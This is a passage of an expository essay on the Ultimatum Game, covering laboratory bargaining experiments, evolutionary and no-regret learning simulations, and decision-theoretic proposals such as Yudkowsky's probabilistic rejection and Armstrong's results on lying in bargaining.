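A more direct way to test the norm explanation is to give people a norm and see whether they keep it. Binmore and Swierzbinski describe an experiment that did this with a version of Rubinstein's bargaining game, in which a coin toss decides who makes the next offer after a refusal. Each unit of money that one player, again called Bob, gave up was worth two to the other, Ann, so the total they divided wasn't fixed. For example, they could have 4 units each, or 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob.

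In Rubinstein's theory, the result again depends on patience. If Ann's patience is d1 and Bob's is d2, Ann expects 12 × (1 − d2) / (2 − d1 − d2) and Bob expects 6 × (1 − d1) / (2 − d1 − d2). With 0.9 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob, Ann expects 8 and Bob expects 2. If we swap their patience, each expects 4.

The subjects first played eight practice games against what they knew was a computer. The experimenters had programmed it to steer some people towards 4 each and others towards 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob. This only partly worked on the second group, who came to expect somewhat more than 7 for Ann. Everyone then played sixteen games against other people, with a new opponent each time, sometimes as Ann and sometimes as Bob.

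| Treatment | Practice aimed at (Ann, Bob) | Theory predicts | What happened over sixteen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | Practice and theory agreed, and play needed no change |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 4, 4 | Agreements moved steadily towards 4 each |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 8, 2 | Little or no movement towards 8 and 2 |
| 4 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | Little or no movement from about 7 and 2.5 |

The comparison between treatments 3 and 4 is the strongest evidence against explaining the results by preferences alone. The rules, the money and the players' patience were the same, and the two groups differed only in their eight practice games. One group stayed near the equal split, while the other stayed where Ann got almost three times as much as Bob. People with fixed preferences who reasoned backwards should have reached the same agreement in both treatments. Binmore and Swierzbinski argue that to explain this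 difference by preferences, we would have to let preferences change so much with training, role and experience that they would explain very little.

But practice can matter even when the players aren't selfish. Two people with the preferences Fehr and Schmidt describe can still have several Nash equilibria in the Ultimatum Game, as in the example with offers of $4, $5 and $6, and they could learn from training which one to expect. The experiment shows that something besides preferences helped to select the agreement, but preferences may also have had an effect.

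In treatment 2, players abandoned what they had practised and moved to the split that Rubinstein's theory predicted. This does not clearly support the theory, because the predicted split was also the equal one, and people who disliked inequality or had brought a norm of equality with them would have moved the same way. In treatment 3, the theory predicted an unequal split, but play stayed close to equality. Opening offers favoured the proposer in every treatment, which suggests that the players understood the advantage of proposing.

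Binmore and Swierzbinski try to explain the results of all four treatments by assuming that some players begin by insisting on the outcome they practised. After each refusal, such a player either keeps insisting or starts to bargain strategically. The model does better if the chance of continuing to insist is 60% for players trained on 4 each but only 20% for those trained on the unequal split, so players' expectations evidently did not come only from their eight practice games against a computer. For prediction, Binmore and Swierzbinski prefer another model, in which players respond to recent agreements but have a small bias towards 4 each in every treatment, even those where they had practised a different outcome. That bias could be a preference for equal shares or a norm from outside the laboratory, and sixteen games are too few to tell whether it would have worn off.

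## Simulated populations that learn to play

Sixteen games are too few to show whether players would eventually have lost their bias towards equal shares, but a computer can run a bargaining game for thousands of rounds. Simulated players can also be designed without everyday norms or feelings about fairness. Those in this section mostly don't reason about each other. They keep strategies that earn high payoffs and drop the others.

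### How successful strategies spread

Gale and colleagues simulate their forty-unit game with one large population of proposers and another of responders, who meet at random. Each player has a fixed offer or threshold from 1 to 40. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the share of proposers who offer i, let π<sub>i</sub> be what that offer earns on average against the current responders, and let π̄ be the average earnings of all proposers. The share then changes over time according to the replicator equation:

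dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = x<sub>i</sub> × (π<sub>i</sub> − π̄)

Offers spread if they earn more than the average and die out if they earn less. If 10% of proposers make an offer that earns 2 units more than the average, that offer's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per unit of time. The responders' thresholds follow the same equation.

The equation comes from biology, where successful types leave more offspring, but Gale and colleagues also derive it from a simple learning rule. Now and then a player compares her payoff with a standard that varies at random. If the payoff falls short, she copies a randomly chosen member of her own population. Players therefore abandon successful strategies less often and copy common ones more often.

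Suppose every offer and every threshold starts with an equal share of its population. At first an offer of 20 earns the most, 10 units on average, because half the responders accept it. Among responders, a threshold of 1 earns the most. Proposers therefore move towards the middle while responders move towards lower thresholds. As high thresholds become rare, lower offers begin to earn more. Offers then fall to 9 and stop there, above the offer of 1 that backward induction predicts.

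They stop because a responder who always receives 9 earns the same with any threshold from 1 to 9, so nothing pushes thresholds lower. A proposer who offers 8 would keep 32 units instead of 31, but she earns less on average if more than one responder in 32 refuses. Offering 1 earns less than offering 9 if more than 8 in 39 responders refuse, or about 21%. The offer can therefore stay at 9 even if almost four fifths of responders would accept anything.

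### Why noisy responders matter

In this calculation, low offers almost disappear, so responders who would refuse them hardly ever pay for it. Gale and colleagues wanted to know whether the result would survive if some players kept making low offers. They therefore assumed that a fraction δ of proposers confuse the game with another one and learn the wrong strategy:

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = (1 − δ) × x<sub>i</sub> × (π<sub>i</sub> − π̄) + δ × (θ<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)

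Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a confused proposer offers i. In the main calculations it is 1/40 for every offer, so the last term pulls all forty shares towards equality. Responders have their own noise level. The table gives the offer that nearly all proposers eventually make.

| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise: 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
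| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The ratio between the two noise levels matters much more than their size. When the levels are equal, the offer is 7, and it rises to 9 when responders are ten times as noisy as proposers. If proposers are a hundred times as noisy as responders, the offer falls to 1. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, so responders with high thresholds earn less. Noisy responders keep adding high thresholds to the population, which makes low offers unprofitable.

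Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers because responders lose less from a mistake. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 loses 1, while a proposer who offers 1 to someone who would accept no less than 2 loses 38. If people pay less attention when less is at stake, responders will make more mistakes as offers fall. When Gale and colleagues built this assumption into the model, the offer settled at 9 in all sixteen versions they report, with responders 2 to 3.5 times as noisy as proposers.

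In a smaller version of the game, the pot is 4 units, and the proposer offers either 2, which the responder always accepts, or 1, which he may refuse. Without noise, we can solve the replicator equations exactly. One third of possible starting mixtures lead to a population where every proposer offers 2, and the other two thirds lead to offers of 1. Gale and colleagues prove that with a little noise, the equal split survives only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers.

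This proof assumes that confused responders accept the low offer half the time. A proposer facing such responders earns 1.5 on average from the low offer and 2 from the equal one. If the low offer left her 5 units instead of 3, she would earn 2.5 on average from it, and the population would end up at low offers however noisy the responders were. In the forty-unit game, the final offer also falls if confused responders favour thresholds near zero. Gale and colleagues report a figure of a little over 20% of the pot, but write that they are "anxious that our results not be remembered for this number".

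The final offer also depends on where the population starts. Gale and colleagues ran the model from 1,600 different starts, in each of which all proposers made the same offer and all responders had the same threshold. When the responders' starting threshold was below 10, the offer ended at that threshold. When it was 10 or more, the offer usually ended at 10, about a quarter of the pot.

Some experimental evidence supports this account. In the Best Shot Game, two players contribute in turn to a project that needs only one large contribution. In a simplified version, if the first player contributes little, the second can contribute a lot, which gives the first player 3.7 and the second 0.4, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. If the first player contributes a lot, the payoffs are reversed. A second player who dislikes unequal splits has a reason to refuse, as in the Ultimatum Game,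 but Prasnikar and Roth found that people played much as backward induction predicts. Gale and colleagues' model predicts the same behaviour. Against a second player who refuses half the time, contributing little earns the first player 1.85 on average, far more than the 0.4 from contributing a lot, so noise can't sustain the outcome that favours the second player.

### Five thousand rounds near one split

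Binmore and Swierzbinski use a simulation from the same line of research to show how slow this learning can be. The simulation starts near the norm of their imagined society, in which proposers keep $7 of the $40 and offer $33. The population stays close to this split for about 5,000 rounds, then moves to one where proposers keep $30 and offer $10, and stays there. They chose the noise to produce this final split, so the simulation is evidence about the speed of learning but not about which split to expect.

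Experimenters often consider about ten rounds enough for learning. An observer who watched any ten of the first 5,000 rounds would see generous offers and no trend, and might conclude that proposers liked giving money away, though the simulated players have no such preference. So stable behaviour in a short experiment doesn't by itself show that people are doing what they want.

A population can also seem to settle long before it does. In one of Gale and colleagues' calculations, proposers had 1% noise and responders 0.1%. The offer looked stable at 9 after each player had had roughly twelve chances to change strategy, but it eventually fell to 3. Gale and colleagues also expect random shocks to produce the backward-induction split, but only after too long a time to matter in a laboratory.

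In the 1995 calculations, however, only 1% of players reconsidered their strategy at each step, so 5,000 simulated rounds would give each player about fifty chances to change, not 5,000. Most experiments allow fewer than fifty, but an experiment could feasibly allow that many. People may also learn faster than the simulated players when they lose more from mistakes. In Andreoni and Blanchard's tournament, thresholds fell by about half in ten days. If learning takes longer than any experiment lasts, experiments can't confirm that people are learning at all.

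### Where the high thresholds come from

Akdeniz and van Veelen object to the way these models introduce new strategies. A confused player in the 1995 model is equally likely to choose any number from 1 to 40, so the average choice is about 20. Selection pushes thresholds towards 1. Random newcomers, or mutants, therefore raise the average threshold because more of the possible numbers are above a low threshold than below it. They call this mutation bias and argue that it poorly explains why people refuse money.

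They find the same bias in the model from Rand, Tarnita and colleagues' *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013). Each of 100 players has an offer and a threshold, both anywhere from nothing to the whole pot, and plays everyone else in both roles. Players who earn more leave more copies of themselves, but a few copies get a random new offer and threshold. If earnings hardly affect who leaves copies, the average offer drifts to half the pot, the midpoint of the range. By choosing how strongly earnings affect copying, a modeller can produce any average offer between zero and half, including the one seen in laboratories.

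Akdeniz and van Veelen reran this model with local mutations, which change an offer or threshold by at most a tenth of the pot. Average offers and thresholds fell considerably. The averages reached laboratory levels only when earnings mattered very little, and other predictions were then wrong. Nearly all the simulated players were alike at most moments, while the population as a whole drifted across the entire range. In real groups, by contrast, people differ greatly from one another and groups differ less. The 1995 model also needed a much higher mutation rate to produce the same average offers when mutations were local.

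Mutation bias can't fully explain the 1995 result, though, because the offer also settled at 9 without any noise. Akdeniz and van Veelen claim that without mutations almost every starting population ends up at the lowest offer. This conflicts with the last entry in the table and with the two-offer game, where a third of starting mixtures lead to equal splits. Without noise, the starting population keeps offers up because many of its responders have high thresholds. The modellers chose that population arbitrarily too. Akdeniz and van Veelen themselves find that when mutations are rare, the 1995 model has several stable equilibria with different offers.

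Their other objection is harder to answer. In these models a higher threshold can only lose a responder money, so it should always be rarer than a lower one, but laboratory thresholds don't follow this pattern. They raise the same objection against random mistakes.

Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, used even smaller mutations, of at most half a percent of the pot, and offers fell close to zero. But when they required each player's offer to equal his own threshold, the population moved to an equal split.

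To see why, suppose one player's number is $3.10 and another's is $3, out of $10. When the first proposes, the second accepts, so the first keeps $6.90 and the second gets $3.10. When the second proposes, the first refuses $3 and both get nothing. Over the two games, the first earns more than twice as much as the second. Small mutations leave few players with exactly the same number, so numbers keep rising until they reach about $5, where the advantage disappears. Above $5, the player with the lower number does better. Page and Nowak suggest that a player might offer the smallest amount he would accept if he used himself as a model of his opponent. The players still care only about money, and linking their offers to their thresholds is enough to make the split equal.

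### A reputation for refusing

Refusing a low offer could also benefit a responder if it led to better offers later. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) let proposers find out what a responder has accepted from others. Each of their 100 players has a usual offer and an acceptance threshold, and plays about fifty games in each role per generation. Whenever a responder accepts an offer, a fraction w of the population hears about it. A proposer then offers the smaller of her usual amount and the lowest amount she knows the responder has accepted. One time in ten, she tests him with a slightly lower offer.

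Suppose the pot is $10, the usual offer is $4, and a responder is offered $3 in the first of his fifty games. Accepting earns him $3 now. But if w is 10%, about five of his next 49 proposers will have heard that he took $3 and will offer him $3 instead of $4, which costs him about $4.90, so he does better to refuse. If w were below about 6%, the loss would be less than $3, and he should accept unless taking later low offers would spread the news further.

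When nobody hears about past deals, offers in the simulation fall close to zero. As w rises, offers approach half the pot, and thresholds settle slightly below them. A reputation for rejecting low offers, like the vow to accept only $99, helps a responder only if the proposer knows of it before making an offer.

However, the equal split follows partly from a restriction. Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies in which the offer and the threshold add up to no more than the pot, so a player who demands $6 as a responder can offer at most $4 as a proposer. They justify the restriction by assuming that people don't expect less as proposers than as responders. Players reach deals only when offers meet thresholds, so a population with similar strategies can't sustain thresholds above half. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that without the restriction, proposers who knew every threshold would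 end up offering almost the whole pot.

Akdeniz and van Veelen removed the restriction and gave proposers a fixed chance of knowing the responder's threshold, from past deals or otherwise. They mention evidence that people can sometimes predict from a stranger's face whether he will refuse. When the chance is zero, proposers take nearly everything, and when it is one, responders do. In between, thresholds rise with the chance. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that real offers would go above half, because proposers can commit more easily than responders, but their model doesn't include this difference.

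Unlike the noise models, this one makes a high threshold profitable, so Akdeniz and van Veelen's objection about the distribution of thresholds doesn't apply. The split depends on how much proposers know about responders, which the rules of the basic game don't specify.

### Learning algorithms without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. Suppose a proposer offers $5 out of $10 in 100 games to responders who would all have accepted $3 but nothing less. She earns $500 but could have earned $700, so her regret is $200, or $2 per game. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per game falls towards zero as it keeps playing, whatever its opponents do.

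According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the whole record of play between two such algorithms in general approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player could have gained by always using one fixed strategy. The strategies in use at the end need not converge, so the algorithms might not settle on a Nash equilibrium. In the Ultimatum Game, the coarse correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and also any alternation between them, such as an offer of $2 with a threshold of $2 in half the games and an offer of $5 with a threshold of $5 in the rest.

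Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, prove a stronger result for the Ultimatum Game. They study the Follow the Regularized Leader family of algorithms, which give more weight to strategies that would have done best so far but limit how much they concentrate on any one. Under mild assumptions, two such algorithms end up playing an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the proof bounds how long this takes. In experiments, the algorithms reach equilibria from a wide range of starting points, including equilibria with very different payoffs for the two players. The same happens in games with several rounds of bargaining.

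The result guarantees that the algorithms will reach some equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which split. Gale and colleagues found much the same, and the mathematics is closely related. One algorithm in the family, multiplicative weights, raises the probability of each strategy in proportion to how well it has done. When the steps are very small, the probabilities follow the replicator equation, which here describes one player's probabilities instead of shares of a population.

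*Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) applies this kind of learning to hiring, where employers and workers bargain over how to split what they gain from working together. It gives conditions under which a learning algorithm reaches an unequal equilibrium in a simplified two-player bargaining game. The inequality comes from repeated play, since the algorithm has no unequal data to learn from. A player's larger share at such an equilibrium is therefore not evidence that the player contributed more.

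The choice of algorithm can also favour one side. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) reports simulations of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. When multiplicative weights played against an algorithm that meets a stricter regret standard, the pair more often settled on the option with the higher payoff for multiplicative weights.

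A responder's algorithm could also account for how the proposer's strategy will change. In a ten-dollar game from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), the proposer offers either $5 or $2, and the responder always accepts $5. If he accepts $2 less than 62.5% of the time, the proposer earns more by offering $5. An algorithm that follows only the responder's immediate gains will always become more willing to accept $2, since $2 is better than nothing. One that gives enough weight to how the proposer will adjust next sometimes becomes less willing, because more frequent refusals of $2 teach her to offer $5.

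## Agents that predict each other: rejecting low offers with a set probability

A responder who teaches proposers to offer more by refusing low offers loses money while they learn. He could avoid this loss if the proposer knew how he would answer before she made her offer. She might have simulated him or read the program he runs on. Whether he would accept $1 then affects whether she offers it.

### Choosing an answer and choosing a policy

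Theories of rational choice disagree about whether this effect should still matter to the responder once he has seen the offer. Under causal decision theory, a player chooses the act with the best consequences and treats whatever the act can't cause as fixed. A responder who follows this theory can't change a $1 offer he has already seen, and accepting makes him a dollar richer, so he accepts. Under evidential decision theory, a player chooses the act that would be the best news about his payoff. Before the offer, he would be glad to learn that he refuses small amounts, since this would suggest that the proposer will offer more. But once he has seen the $1, refusing gives him no new evidence about the offer, so he accepts too. A proposer who foresees that either responder will accept $1 offers $1.

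Logical decision theory is a family of theories in which a player chooses the output of his decision procedure and takes into account everyone who has predicted that output. In the updateless versions, a responder who has seen the offer still judges his whole policy as he would have before the game. If he accepts everything, the proposer foresees it and offers $1. A proposer who decides causally or evidentially will offer $9 if she foresees that he refuses anything less, because $1 for herself is better than nothing. So he adopts the policy of refusing everything below $9.

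The vow to accept only $99 worked in the same way, but this responder has signed no contract and is simply someone who would refuse $8. A causal decision theorist can object that if he were offered $8 anyway, refusing would cost him $8 and gain him nothing. His defender can answer that a proposer who predicts him correctly never makes that offer, so he never loses the $8.

The defence is weaker when prediction is unreliable. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that if the proposer doesn't know the responder, turning down her $2 just costs him $2. But refusing low offers can earn him more even if she predicts poorly. Suppose that with probability p she foresees his policy and offers the least he will accept, and that she otherwise offers $1. Refusing everything below $5 earns him 5p dollars on average, while accepting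 everything earns him $1, so refusing earns more if p is above 20%. If he refuses everything below $9, p only has to be above about 11%.

### When both players choose policies

The proposer can reason in the same way. If she offers $1 to everyone, including people who would refuse it, a responder who foresees this can't get more than $1 from her, so he does best to accept. Each player therefore wants to keep a fixed policy while the other adjusts. If only one player's policy is fixed, that player gets $9. If both are fixed, they both get nothing. If both plan to adjust, each waits to find out what the other will do, and the rules don't specify who should stop waiting.

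Acting first doesn't help here, because each player can work out the other's policy before either acts. Yudkowsky points out that the proposer must not offer $9 to every responder who has made himself reject anything less, or responders will have a reason to make themselves that way. By the same reasoning, the responder must not accept $1 from every proposer who has made himself unable to offer more. If both players follow this reasoning and refuse to give in, they both get nothing.

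Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to solve this problem. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also thinks such agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments overconfident. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has derived a solution for two such players from a formal theory. He instead offers an informal rule for limiting the damage when they disagree.

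### Accepting five times in six

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. He accepts any offer of $5 or more. If the proposer offers x dollars, where x is less than 5, he accepts with some probability p and otherwise refuses. She keeps 10 − x when he accepts and nothing when he refuses, so she earns (10 − x) × p on average. He wants this to be less than the $5 she could have had by making the fair offer:

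(10 − x) × p < 5, so p < 5 / (10 − x)

He therefore sets p just below 5 / (10 − x). This is probabilistic rejection. The table gives the limits that the figures approach.

| Offer | Chance that he accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss from the pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
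| $2 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

At exactly these probabilities, the proposer would be indifferent between all five offers. To make her prefer offering $5, the responder accepts each lower offer slightly less often, with larger reductions for lower offers. If he reduces the acceptance probability by one percentage point for every dollar by which the offer falls short of $5, she averages $4.94 from offering $4 and $4.64 from offering $1. The further her offer falls below the $5 he considers fair, the less she earns on average.

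This policy and an offer of $5 form a Nash equilibrium with the same split as a threshold of $5. The two policies differ only in how they treat offers below $5, which a proposer who predicts correctly and wants only money would not make. If offered $4, a responder with the firm threshold gets nothing, while one who rejects probabilistically averages $3.33. Neither policy is subgame perfect, because accepting $4 always pays the responder more than refusing it.

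Other random policies also make $5 the best offer but lose more money to rejected offers. For instance, a responder could accept each offer with a probability equal to the share of the pot he is offered. The proposer would then earn the most on average by offering $5, but the responder would accept that offer only half the time and a $4 offer only 40% of the time. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the responder accepts each low offer as often as he can without giving the proposer a reason to make it.

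A responder who demands too much can end up with less. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post that applies Yudkowsky's rule to the ten-dollar game, suggests accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best offer then rises to two thirds of the pot, but the responder accepts it only 44% of the time and averages $2.96, less than he would get with the rule that asks for half.

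### An honest disagreement

The rule matters most when the players sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer thinks that $6 for herself and $4 for the responder is fair, perhaps because she did more of the work, while the responder thinks $5 each is fair. She offers $4, and he accepts with a probability just under five sixths. On average she gets just under $5, he gets about $3.33, and together they lose about $1.67. If he had instead rejected every offer below $5, they would have lost all $10.

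She could have earned slightly more by offering $5, but always giving in to people who think they deserve more than she considers fair would reward them for thinking so. She can protect herself by randomising too. Suppose she foresees his rule and offers $5 with a probability of 40% and $4 otherwise. He then averages 0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $3.33 = $4, which is what he would have got by accepting her view of fairness from the start. She averages $5 from either offer. Their combined average loss falls to $1, and if each lowers these probabilities slightly, neither can gain by exaggerating what is fair.

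She can treat a responder with a firm threshold similarly. If she thinks an equal split is fair and he refuses everything below $9, she offers $9 with a probability just under five ninths and otherwise makes an offer he will refuse. He averages just under $5, so he gains nothing over an equal split by demanding more. She averages only about 55 cents, but she would get nothing if she always offered less than $9.

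### The 2013 proposal and Armstrong's alternative

Yudkowsky first described the idea without random refusals. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considers two agents that play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four rounds of mutual cooperation therefore give (12, 12), and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8).

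Suppose your opponent will agree only to a plan in which you cooperate in all four rounds and he defects in one. That gives you 9 points and him 14. You would gain a point over (8, 8) by agreeing, but Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read your code will offer you this plan instead of (12, 12).

Now suppose your opponent honestly thinks that (11, 13) is fair. (The numbers are rough, since the most he could get while leaving you 11 is about 12.7.) If you agree to it, you reward him for that opinion. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because he gets less than the 12 he would have had under your idea of fairness. He can accept it too, because you get less than the 11 you would have had under his. Both of you still do better than (8, 8). Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in the fair one.

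In practice, each agent would prepare a list of outcomes that get steadily more unfair to itself and worse for the other agent, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). They would then settle on an outcome that both lists allow, or make no deal if there is none.

A commenter on the post suggested the random version. If you accept (11, 13) with 80% probability and otherwise defect throughout, your opponent averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as in your fair outcome, and you average 10.4. With a probability slightly below 80%, this is the rule for the Ultimatum Game, except that the disagreement point is (8, 8) instead of (0, 0).

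Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had already written about bargaining and dishonesty, replied with a simpler solution. Each player names a fair outcome, and each receives what the other thinks is fair for them. In the four-round example, you get 11 and your opponent gets 12. In the ten-dollar disagreement, the proposer gets $5 because the responder thinks that is fair for her, and he gets $4 because she thinks that is fair for him. The remaining $1 goes to nobody. These payoffs equal the players' average payoffs when both randomised. Another commenter found that if both players choose Yudkowsky's lists to suit themselves, they approach Armstrong's outcome in general, because each loses by making the other's payoff fall faster than necessary.

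The dispute was about what happens when the penalty for an unfair demand is exactly zero. Under Armstrong's solution, when two players disagree about what is fair, exaggerating your fair share doesn't change your own payoff but lowers the other player's. One commenter imagines "pirates", agents who care first about their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever hurts the other player most. A pirate proposer could declare that $0 is a fair share for the responder and still collect her own $5, though even a tiny penalty would stop her.

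The same commenter concedes that such a penalty is blackmail, but thinks it acceptable because giving in to it costs the other player nothing. The commenter also expects that agents who could read each other's decision procedures perfectly would shrink the penalty towards zero. Whether a near-zero penalty is safe depends on who else is in the population, as Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion. Suppose each player receives the smaller of what he claims for himself and what the other allows him, and most people claim $5 and allow $5. A few lenient people claim only $3 and allow the other player $7. Someone who switches to claiming $7 and allowing $3 still gets $5 from most people and gets $7 instead of $5 from the lenient ones, so everyone has a reason to switch. But when two people who have switched meet, each gets $3 and they waste $4. With a penalty for overclaiming, someone who switched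 would lose money against the majority, and the gain from a few lenient people wouldn't make up for it.

### Why efficient rules reward lying

Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proved that no bargaining rule can always choose an efficient outcome, treat interchangeable players alike and never reward anyone for lying about their preferences. Yudkowsky later proposed a solution that deliberately gives up some of the pot.

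If the proposer values money linearly and the responder's utility is the square root of his share, Nash's formula gives the responder $3.33. He would get $5 by falsely claiming to value money linearly too.

Armstrong's proof uses two cases to cover every rule of this kind. Ann and Bob choose one of five outcomes or a lottery over them. Each cell below gives Ann's utility, then Bob's.

| Outcome | True utilities, case 1 | Stated utilities, both cases | True utilities, case 2 |
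|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If Ann and Bob are both honest, symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose B in case 1 and E in case 2. But if Bob lies in case 1 by saying that B is worth only 0.4 to him, and Ann lies in case 2 by overstating what B and D are worth to her, their stated utilities are identical in the two cases, so the rule has to choose the same thing in both.

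Given those stated utilities, an efficient choice is a lottery either between A and B or between B and C. If the rule gives A any chance, Bob gains by lying in case 1, because he truly values A at 1 and B at 0.95 and would have got 0.95 by being honest. If the rule gives A no chance, Ann gains by lying in case 2, because she truly values B at 0.6 and C at 1 and would have got 0.55 by being honest.

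The proof shows only that lying sometimes benefits the liar. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows how much a liar can gain under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. A liar who knows the other player's preferences can get any outcome that both players prefer to no deal, by claiming that every other outcome is worse for him than no deal. In the ten-dollar game, a responder can claim that he would rather have nothing than $8 or less. Only the $9 offer then remains, so the rule selects it. If the proposer also claims that he would rather have nothing than offer more than $1, no split remains and both get nothing.

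Wasting part of the pot doesn't by itself remove the incentive to lie. In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extends the result to inefficient bargaining rules. The only rules he finds that never reward lying are versions of a random dictatorship, in which a coin toss decides who chooses the outcome. For two people who value money linearly, this costs nothing on average, because each has an even chance of getting all $10. But in case 1 above, Ann would choose C and Bob would choose A, so each would average 0.5 instead of the 0.95 that B would give each of them.

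Probabilistic rejection protects the responder against exaggerated claims about fairness, but the responder still has to know what a deal is worth to the other player. Suppose the buyer of the used car values it at $8,000 but convinces the seller that he values it at $7,000. She values it at $5,000, so she thinks the halfway price of $6,000 is fair and is certain to accept it. He gains $2,000 instead of the $1,500 he would have gained at $6,500. Armstrong suggests finding out what the other player wants, for example by inspecting its code, or hiding one's own preferences so that a liar doesn't know which lie to tell.

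The proposer's alternatives also matter, as Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 post. Suppose a proposer whose $4 offer is refused can still get $5 from a fair deal with another responder. The refusal then leaves her no worse off than if she had made a fair offer first, so any chance that the first responder accepts $4 makes the low offer worth trying. To deter it, he has to refuse it every time.

### The same rule with a fair share of $9

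The same derivation works for fair shares other than $5. If the responder thinks his fair share is f dollars, he accepts a lower offer x with a probability just under (10 − f) / (10 − x). With f = 9, he accepts $5 with a probability just under one fifth, and the proposer averages just under $1 from any offer below $9. If she wants only money and takes his policy as given, she offers $9. Probabilistic rejection can therefore make any split an equilibrium, just as thresholds can.

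The rule changes how much money the players lose when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer always offers $5 because she thinks it fair. If the responder's fair share is $6, he accepts about 80% of the time and each averages about $4. If his fair share is $7, each averages about $3, and if it is $9, about $1. Every dollar he adds to his fair share costs each of them a dollar. The rule therefore works well only when the players have similar ideas of fairness.

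Yudkowsky uses $5 because it is the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player's average is $5. But this is another formula for fairness, and a player can prefer a different one without making a mistake in reasoning. The 2013 post openly assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and covers only how to use it. A commenter on the 2026 post argues that such a definition has to come from outside the game, because the players' utilities have no common unit.

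The 2026 post also raises the question of why refusing less than $5 isn't a threat. A proposer plans to offer $1 and isn't trying to hurt anyone. The responder then warns her that both will get nothing if she offers less than $5. Rejecting her offer would harm him as well, and he benefits from the warning only if she gives in, which is how people on the forum usually define a threat. They also commonly say that one should never give in to threats, which would mean the proposer should ignore him.

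Some replies appeal to a shared standard under which refusing less than half is legitimate and refusing less than $9 is a threat. This may describe how people use the word "threat". But it assumes that an equal split is already the standard, so it gives a proposer who rejects that standard no reason to adopt it. An equal split stands out when the players' positions are similar, and that may be enough for them to coordinate on it. It is then a focal point in Schelling's sense, and the rejection probabilities only discourage proposers from offering less.

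### Proving that the refusal was random

The proposer has to believe the responder's probabilities before she makes her offer, and she can't check them in a single game. If he refuses $4, she can't tell whether he rolled a die or refuses every offer below $5. He also has a reason to accept more often than his probabilities require. When the roll means he should refuse $4, he would be $4 better off accepting, and a proposer who expects him to accept will offer $4 or less.

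*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried a version of the rule at work. Before a yearly performance review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the highest rating. His chance of staying would be 90% with an average rating, 70% with a below-average rating and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered to fix the result in advance with a hash, a digital fingerprint of a number he could reveal later, but his employer didn't think it necessary.

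A hash would stop the responder from changing his number after seeing the offer, but he could still try many numbers beforehand until he found one with a result he liked. The proposer should therefore contribute a number too, so that combining the two gives a draw that neither player controls.

The anecdote shows that someone can announce such a policy without losing his job, but not that the policy got him a better rating. He ran a risk analytics team, though, and his managers were used to thinking in probabilities. One commenter warns that in most workplaces, colleagues would remember him as someone who plays tricky games when he doesn't get his way.

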